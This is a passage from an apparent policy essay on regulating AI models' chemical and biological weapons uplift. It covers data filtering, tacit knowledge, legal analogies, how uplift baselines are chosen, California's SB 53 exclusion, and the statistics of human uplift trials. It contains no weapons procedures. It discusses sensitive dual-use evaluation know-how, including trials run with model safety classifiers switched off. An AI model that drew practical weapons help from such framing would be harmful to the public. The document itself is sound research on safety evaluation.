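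Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range to 5 billion parameters. The firm AE Studio carried out the work with Anthropic. Their method lets a model learn from text on a sensitive subject but confines what it learns to a removable group of artificial neurons, called a module. Deleting the module worked about as well as filtering at all seven model sizes they tested. They conclude that filtering itself "scales favorably".

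The simplest version of the derivability worry, that a somewhat larger model fills the gap by itself, looks wrong for models of this size. The experiments are a weaker guide to the leading models. Both scaling results are based on how well a model predicts text on the forbidden subject, and a model that predicts medical articles poorly could still answer a medical question correctly if it had time to reason and a search tool, as the leading models do. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, still lists compositional generalisation (combining familiar pieces into something new) among the open challenges.

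Filtering has also worked less well outside language models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on biological data, the filtered knowledge took minimal effort to restore or had never really been removed.

### Whether the forbidden part can be separated

The argument for capability clauses does not cover whether a developer could comply with one and still have a useful model. That depends on whether a model can be good at the permitted parts of biology and poor at the prohibited ones.

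Some of the filtering results are encouraging. Rathi and Radford's models lost most of their medical ability with no noticeable drop on exam questions in biology or other subjects. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology at the setting they chose, but performance in those two subjects fell the most when they filtered too aggressively.

Deciding what to remove is also hard. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on their artificial test documents slightly raised the model's weapons score when they added it to the filter. They suspected that real documents differ from the artificial ones and that harm is difficult to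 define in a written instruction.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. One filter dropped only the articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to relearn the lost biology after the narrow filter and 92 million after the strict one, so removing the three neighbouring subjects made biology only slightly harder to relearn.

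Removable modules partly avoid this problem, because a developer can keep a module in one version of the model and delete it from another. With four sensitive subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible versions, and a vetted laboratory could get a version with the virology module. But that module contains both what a vaccine researcher needs and what an attacker needs, so the method separates knowledge by subject, not by use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

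These experiments also remove facts, while a capability clause forbids helping someone succeed at a task. Much of what a beginner lacks in a laboratory is ordinary competence, such as keeping samples uncontaminated or working out why a procedure failed. Suppose a clause sets the limit at 10 percentage points of uplift and a model gives 15, of which 12 come from ordinary laboratory advice and 3 from facts specific to weapons. (Real contributions would not add up so neatly.) A developer who removed every weapons-specific fact would still be over the limit, at 12 points, and would have to make the model worse at biology to comply.

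Permitted and forbidden knowledge overlap, which lets derived knowledge escape an exposure clause. The overlap is also a problem for a capability clause, because if the dangerous ability consists largely of general scientific skill, the clause forbids that skill too. Drafters can reduce this problem by raising the threshold or by judging the deployed system with its safeguards. A system that answers a student's questions about cell culture but refuses to help with a weapon in effect separates the two uses, even though the underlying model does not. But judging the deployed system makes the rule depend on safeguards, which were not part of the argument for capability clauses.

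I don't consider separability settled either way. The successful cases involve factual recall in small models, and nobody has shown separability for practical help from a leading model.

### Written instructions and practical skill

Premise 3 assumes that a tester can measure how much a model helps. For a physical task, that is straightforward only if the model's written answers predict well what people could do with them. The dispute is over tacit knowledge, or practical understanding. James Frank doubted that a few sheets of paper could transfer it.

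Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is important in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons programme. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant took five years to succeed in producing it. The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took years of further experiments.

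Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not remove this obstacle. Instructions from a model are only text, and a novice cannot tell when they are wrong. Some skills are unconscious, so the people who have them cannot write them down, and others belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up. She thinks experts are better able to use a model's advice, though they would still have to check it in the laboratory. If she is right, models will normally help experts but not novices.

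Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They believe that safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist without formal expertise who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, and they review past efforts to write down the steps of work with pathogens. They also question three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judge the guidance accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, they also argue that existing benchmarks miss the help that models give to skilled people as well as to beginners.

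Both sides rely on a few cases chosen after their outcomes were known. The tasks also differed, since the Soviet plant had to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, while the Norwegian worked alone on a conventional explosive. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models are evidence that the instructions were good, but they don't show whether a novice could have followed them.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) offers a little direct laboratory evidence. It describes a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Anthropic's model Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a bottleneck than many people think, though a study with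 eight participants and fairly basic tasks is too limited to establish this.

The dispute over tacit knowledge matters to a capability clause mainly because it affects which test to use. If tacit knowledge is a large obstacle, a written exam will overstate how much a model helps a novice, and regulators who rely on one will restrict models that would not have helped. If it is a small obstacle, a written exam is a reasonable and much cheaper substitute for a laboratory trial. Some exams try to cover practical skill directly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the Virology Capabilities Test above WMDP partly because its questions target tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but not all of it.

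The wording of the task also matters. She stresses that a dangerous organism is not yet a weapon, because someone still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and spread it. A clause against helping someone design a weapon covers a stage where written knowledge helps a great deal. Extending the clause to making and using the weapon adds the stages where her evidence is strongest.

### Two older rules that moved from lists to function

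Lawmakers faced a version of the derivability problem with chemicals. If a treaty bans a list of poisons, a chemist can invent one that is not on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this with the general purpose criterion. It treats every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The definition of a toxic chemical applies "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", which is much the same idea as premise 2.

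The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit, but do not limit what is banned. Chlorine is on none of them because water companies use it as a disinfectant, yet it counts as a chemical weapon when someone intends to use it as one. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, member states added that agent's chemical family to the schedules, although using those chemicals as weapons was already illegal.

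Because the convention is this broad, governments and inspectors have to judge purpose case by case. They can compare a plant's stocks with its orders and ask whether a legitimate business would need that much. Inspectors could not do the same under a capability clause for AI, because a general-purpose assistant has no declared use to compare its knowledge with. A strict capability clause would also forbid the model whatever its owner intended, whereas the convention lets people possess dangerous materials for good reasons. Checking who is asking a model for information, and why, is closer to the convention's approach.

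American policy on risky pathogen research made a similar change. Rules from 2014 applied to seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins, and a separate framework from 2017 covered the enhancement of potential pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to replace them, due to take effect a year later. The new policy still used a list for one category of research, but expanded it. It defined the higher-risk category by expected outcome, covering work that researchers could reasonably anticipate would produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whichever organism they started from.

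Under this policy, people had to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had done. The scientist in charge made the first assessment, the institution reviewed it, and for the higher-risk category the federal funding agency also reviewed it. They had to agree on what was reasonable to anticipate and how severe a disease would have to be. Testing an AI model is easier in one respect, because the model already exists and the tester can see how it answers questions. But the tester still has to predict what people will do with the answers.

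President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. It gave the Office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed that September without a replacement. The order's definition also relies on outcomes. It covers research that seeks or achieves certain results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that could have "significant societal consequences". Agencies therefore had to decide which projects met that description without the new policy to guide them.

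## The baseline: uplift compared with what

Uplift has so far meant a difference, p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is a person's chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance with the baseline tools alone. Researchers also report it as a ratio:

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio. The ratio is easy to grasp, and because it has no units, researchers can compare a task scored in percentages with one scored in items per minute.

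The baseline can matter more than the choice of formula. In this invented example, a novice with a new model completes some task 30% of the time:

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 20 points | 3 |
| Today's internet, minus generative AI | 12% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| Today's free AI models | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 |

Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. For the same model and the same novice, the developer breaks the law if the regulator's baseline is the tools of 2021, but complies comfortably if it is today's free models. Writing the limit as a difference of 10 percentage points gives the same two results.

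### The starting level

A ratio also means little without its baseline. In 2025 Anthropic reported a written trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and set a fivefold uplift as the sign of "significant additional risk". Epoch AI pointed out that participants with only the internet had scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. The threshold could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores.

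When the score is a chance of success, the highest possible ratio is 1 ÷ p₀, where p₀ is the baseline chance. With a 25% baseline the maximum is 4, so no model could reach a fivefold threshold, however dangerous it was. A fivefold uplift raises a 10% baseline by 40 percentage points, a 1% baseline by 4, and a 0.1% baseline by 0.4.

Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which puzzled Epoch AI's analysts. Their best guess was that the company had divided the difference by the score with the model:

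raw uplift = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Under that formula, a fivefold ratio always gives 0.8, so the two figures agree. But a reader who took 0.8 as a plain difference would expect a rise of 80 percentage points, which is also impossible from a starting rate of 25%.

The ratio is still useful for rare events. If a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the same number of attempts would produce ten times as many successes. At a baseline of zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. In a small trial, that sign could easily be false. If none of 20 people succeed without the model, their true chance of success could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

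Neither form takes account of how many people try. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include this by measuring harm instead of success. For each type of attack they calculate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. A model that doubled the number of attackers but left each one's chance of success unchanged would show no uplift in a trial but would double the expected harm.

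This method needs an estimate of how much harm already happens. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A rule against adding 1% to annual harm would set the limit at $10 billion using the top of that interval, $1 billion using the bottom, and $166 million using the FBI figure. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number.

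### The baselines in use

OpenAI measures uplift against the tools of a fixed year, 2021. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. This means help they would lack even with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". Those tools include search engines and online journals but not ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The novices are people with a basic relevant technical background, not random members of the public.

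In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code. It keeps the 2021 comparison for the middle of its three CBRN tiers. The lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but doesn't give a date for the comparison. A model that far outperforms the tools of 2021 but barely improves on a 2026 search engine, with its AI-written answers, seems to fit both tiers. This overlap matters legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, though the statute itself doesn't mention 2021.

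According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind compares its models with a world "without generative AI", at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, with no stated comparison. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Today's world without generative AI would still differ from the world of 2021, because researchers have since published more papers, and useful equipment and services may have become cheaper. In the invented example, these changes account for 2 of the 20 points of uplift, and a comparison with 2021 wrongly attributes those 2 points to the model. But a present-day world without generative AI is difficult to reconstruct, because people have used AI to write many of the web pages that a novice would find.

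The open internet is a more practical baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues would let people without the model use search engines, documentation and other common tools, so that the study doesn't understate what they can do without it. Both sides of any comparison also need the same tools. OpenAI lowered the score of its GPT-6 Astra model on one biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Astra had used web search during the test, while the models it was compared with had not.

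A developer can also compare a new model with the models people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They called it marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to the risk from closed models and from older technology such as search engines. They objected to studies that showed a model giving out dangerous information without checking whether a search engine would also have provided it.

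### Moving and fixed baselines

Marginal risk is probably the most useful figure for a single release. If novices succeed 25% of the time with a free model and would succeed 30% of the time with a new one, withholding the new model prevents a rise of only 5 percentage points. But if developers repeat this argument for each release, the small increases can add up.

Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time without AI, and the law forbids any model that raises their success rate by 10 points or more over the best model on the market. If each new model adds 5 points, novices will succeed half the time after eight releases, and no developer will have broken the law. A limit set as a ratio can be even more permissive. Under a twofold limit, four releases that each multiply the success rate by 1.5 would take it from 10% to just over 50%. A company could also split one large advance into several small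 releases to stay within the limit.

For a lawmaker, the better baseline is a world in which every developer under the law complies. A company has some excuse for treating its rivals' models as given, because it cannot recall them, but a legislature has less, because its rule binds those rivals too. Attackers would then still have the open-weight models that people have already downloaded and whatever developers abroad release.

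A fixed baseline prevents this build-up but describes people's real alternatives less accurately every year. An average chatbot in 2026 may beat the tools of 2021 by a wide margin, so the comparison does little to identify which new models add to the danger. Infobae reports that OpenAI still rated its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in October 2026. Such a rating is a reason to keep safeguards, but it does not show how much the release added to what people already had.

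That loss of information is tolerable when the rating only triggers safeguards, but a prohibition tied to a 2021 baseline could eventually forbid a model that gives people nothing they don't already have on their phones. Lawmakers could update the baseline every few years, but each update would mean they no longer count any of the uplift that had accumulated since the last one.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

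OpenAI combines a fixed threshold with a moving response. Its High level stays tied to 2021, but the safeguards it requires at that level can change if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
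- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

The argument for this provision is that one company's safeguards do limited good once attackers have an equally capable model without filters. Attackers then have little reason to struggle with OpenAI's model, so its refusals mostly inconvenience legitimate researchers, who might move to the less careful company. Announcing the change publicly gives outsiders a chance to object, which they wouldn't get if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards quietly.

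Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it. One weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased. Each in a series of small relaxations could seem negligible, as each release did in the moving baseline example. The promise to stay ahead of the rival gives limited protection, because the least careful developer sets the standard that OpenAI must exceed. If that company's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep this promise by stopping 21%, though it would still have to meet the overall risk condition.

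Anterola and colleagues describe the wider danger as a race to the bottom, in which a company that adopts weaker or less verifiable thresholds puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. They propose a common minimum for all companies, with a shared way of measuring it.

Rivals' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that step. The group counts only other companies' models, so OpenAI cannot use its own last release to justify the next one, but two companies could still produce the same build-up by each citing the other's releases.

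OpenAI may change all of this. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because the existing text no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### Information that is already public

California's SB 53 uses an exclusion instead of a date. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that a model gives its users if the public can already get it, in a "substantially similar form", from somewhere other than a foundation model (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some exclusion of this kind is sensible. Without one, a developer might have to treat a model as a catastrophic risk for repeating a library chemistry textbook.

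The vetoed SB 1047 had an earlier version of SB 53's exclusion, which left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a model covered by the bill. Since the bill covered only very large and expensive models, a developer could have pointed to a smaller chatbot as the public source. SB 53 rules that out because its exclusion requires a source other than a foundation model, and its definition of a foundation model has no minimum size. The online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* paraphrases the exclusion as covering information accessible without a "frontier model", the law's term for the largest models. Under that wording, every capable small model would have reduced the risk attributed to larger ones, much as in the moving baseline.

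The statute does not close this route completely. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, a court would have to decide whether the source of the information is the website or the model that wrote the answer.

SB 53 also has no test for how hard the information is to find. SB 1047 took account of this by referring to an ordinary person and reasonable access. A thesis in a university archive may be publicly accessible even if no novice would come across it. A model that finds the thesis and explains it could give a novice a great deal of uplift, but the developer could argue that the exclusion applies.

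### Whether a synthesis is "substantially similar"

The hardest case is an answer that combines facts from many public sources. For example, a model might use only facts from 40 published papers to write one clear set of instructions that nobody has published.

A developer could argue that the exclusion applies to each fact separately. It would then cover most of what a model could say about weapons, because so much of the underlying science is published. The Nth Country physicists worked from open literature, and if a model did the same, its developer could claim the exclusion for nearly every sentence of its output. The law would apply to little beyond secrets and new discoveries.

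A regulator could reply that "form" must refer to how the information is put together. Much of the work an expert does for a novice is selecting the right papers and putting the steps in order. Jasper Götting's contrast between a synthesised answer and a search for the pieces rests on the same point. But if small differences counted, a developer could almost never rely on the exclusion, because hardly any public document matches an answer written for one user's question.

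The regulator's view fits the words better. If only the facts mattered, the legislature would not have needed to mention their form, and "substantially" already allows for differences in wording. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court similarly found a vast difference between a compiled criminal record and the same entries scattered through courthouse files, although each entry was public. That case was about privacy under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so it does not settle the meaning of SB 53, but it shows that judges can treat compiling public facts as a real change in how accessible they are.

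SB 53 also uses mismatched terms for what it covers and what it excludes, covering "expert-level assistance" but excluding "information". A model that diagnoses a user's failed experiment is giving assistance, and no library holds that diagnosis. A developer might answer that the diagnosis only applies published principles. Courts do not appear to have tested this point, which matters a good deal if practical troubleshooting is what novices lack most.

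Under either view, the exclusion makes the source of the knowledge matter again. Two models could give a novice the same 20 points of uplift, one by repeating a published manual and the other by working out steps that nobody has published. Only the second model's advice clearly counts towards catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The law therefore still covers derived knowledge, but someone has to show that no public source contains it. That could mean searching paywalled journals, foreign-language books, deleted web pages and leaked files, and the search would gather dangerous material in one place. A developer can more easily show that the information was public if its model learned it from the open web, because the developer can produce the page from its training data. Training records, which a capability clause was supposed to make unnecessary, could then be the developer's best defence.

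## Trials that measure uplift in people

Once a baseline is chosen, the uplift formula requires people's success rates with and without the model. The most direct way to measure these is a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. In the few published trials of biological and weapons-related tasks, results range from no measurable benefit to more than three times as many correct answers, depending largely on what the participants had to do.

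### How a trial works

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Like any uplift trial, it involved recruiting people, assigning them to groups, setting a task, grading the results and comparing the groups.

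Before recruiting, researchers must decide who counts as a novice. Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Of the 153 people who took part, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences. In a study at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) required most volunteers to have passed at least one relevant college course, reasoning that someone with no training could not act on a model's advice. A capability clause that refers to "novices" without defining them could mean either group.

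An independent statistician then randomly assigned Active Site's participants, 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus AI models. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, patience and other traits the researchers cannot measure, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models. The model group could use the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool that they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

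The task in an uplift trial has to be a harmless stand-in. Making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Active Site used a benign virus and set five laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Nobody can test directly whether success with a safe virus predicts success with a dangerous one. As a partial check, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that results on the stand-in predict results on other safe tasks that resemble it.

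Graders should not know which group a result came from, because their expectations could affect the score. Active Site's participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers who had no part in the grading mixed the samples from both groups. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Before comparing the groups, researchers should fix the main outcome and register it publicly. Otherwise they could measure 20 things and report whichever came out best. Active Site's main outcome was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, because leaving them out could have made the groups less alike.

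Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the person and the model achieved the result together or the person simply copied the model's answer.

### The early trials on paper

In the first trials, people wrote plans. In a study published in 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. Reviewing the earlier work, Gupta and colleagues note that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were and that the models dated from the summer of 2023.

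In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift, because none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction reduces the risk of false positives across many tests by lowering the significance threshold for each one, so with ten tests the threshold falls from the usual 5% to 0.5%.

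Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, reviewed the figures and argued that the correction was too strict and the results were more worrying than OpenAI had suggested. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about uplift trials in general. They recommend reporting results both with and without the correction, because failing to notice a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

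Anthropic's 2025 trial, which tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, found a much larger effect with far fewer people. Participants had up to two days, and the model-assisted groups could use Claude without its safeguards along with basic internet resources. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the firms SepalAI and Mercor, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues give the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so the Opus 4 group must have averaged about 63%.

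About nine people per group can be enough to show that a model helps, because a graded score contains more information than a pass or a fail. But that is too few to show how much it helps. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% range for the 38-point rise would be about 18 to 58 points. If the internet group's 25% is treated as exact, that is an uplift of between 1.7 and 3.3 times. Under a law with a twofold limit, a developer could not tell from such a trial whether its model exceeded the limit.

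### The laboratory result

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed Active Site's three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues give a p-value of 0.759, which means that if the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about three times in four.

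The result is inconclusive because so few people finished. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Because so few people in the internet group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

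A standard formula gives the size of trial needed to detect a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power at the 5% level:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

= 7.84 × (0.062 + 0.115) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The total is 640 people, about four times as many as Active Site recruited. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and would reduce the total to about 500, or 250 per group. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, which adds up to nearly 23,000 hours. At the same attendance, 640 people would spend about 95,000 hours in the laboratory.

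Larger effects are much easier to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as fivefold, and recruiting enough people to detect it with 95% power. From a baseline of 6.6%, a fivefold uplift would take only about 53 people per group to detect, so Active Site's trial was large enough. Its confidence interval also rules out a fivefold uplift for these models, participants and tasks, but not a doubling, so whether the trial is reassuring depends on the smallest uplift that would be a concern.

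The model group did better on some of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The model group also finished that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the gap in success rates was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is a little less trustworthy, because having a model might have affected who kept coming.

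Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, reports 16 out of 17. Either way, the models seem to have helped people start and get further, even though they did not help more people finish in eight weeks.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a hypothetical further task, typical of this kind, the estimated uplift was 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. For completing the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered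 outcome.

Uplift in a laboratory does not necessarily raise the risk of harm by the same factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they expected other obstacles, such as getting the materials, to stop most attempts.

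One earlier laboratory trial shows how hard it is to choose a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three of five, but reports only one further success in that group, which would make two.

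Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task had been too easy, partly because experts helped people who got stuck. If most people can succeed with the internet alone, a model has little room to improve their results. They recommend a task that almost nobody can do unaided. Active Site used such a task, but detecting a small effect on a very low success rate takes hundreds of people. Detecting a doubling from 25% to 50% would take only about 55 people per group. Romero-Severson and colleagues would largely give up on statistical significance and record in detail how people use the model and where they fail. Those records would help a developer improve its safeguards, but a regulator could not use them to determine whether a model exceeds a numerical limit.

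### Biology tasks on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger uplift on problems that people solve at a computer. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio. They noted that Anthropic's small trials had contributed to stricter safety measures for Opus 4 but had tested only one model at a time. Participants in their study could use several models and compare the answers.

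The study covered eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science background worked through the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the coding and longer problems, usually one each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues state that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%, so a regulator who read 4.16 as a ratio of success rates would overstate the uplift. The two ratios are nearly equal when success rates are near zero, but they diverge as success becomes more common. A rise from 50% to 80% gives an odds ratio of 4, although the success rate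 is only 1.6 times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The comparison favours the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The researchers also had the models take the tests alone:

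| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

In the first two rows, people would have done better if they had submitted the model's answer unchanged. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models did better. For a regulator, this means a trial with people may understate what a model can provide, because the result includes the users' mistakes. A user who learned to trust the model more would get better answers from the same model.

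Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, is the clear exception. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But a few participants found the exact questions online, which could also explain the result. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early for this reason, but the result may still be too high.

Models gave no uplift on one task, a long virology problem based on a published paper. Both groups received the paper, and participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. Even so, the result suggests that much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, and that this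 value would disappear if the baseline already included that source.

### Amazon's rule for what counts

A trial can produce a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter, so someone also has to decide how large an effect would count. Gupta and colleagues set a rule for this before running their study, published in July 2026. They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants, who wrote plans for misusing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials in fictional scenarios but did not carry out any part of them.

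The participants worked in three groups. The control group planned for one day with the internet and no model. The treatment group planned for one day with an unreleased AI model. The crossover group planned for a day without the model, then came back to revise the same plans with it. The researchers measured "generative uplift", which is help with writing a plan from nothing, by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model. They measured "revisionist uplift", which is help with improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

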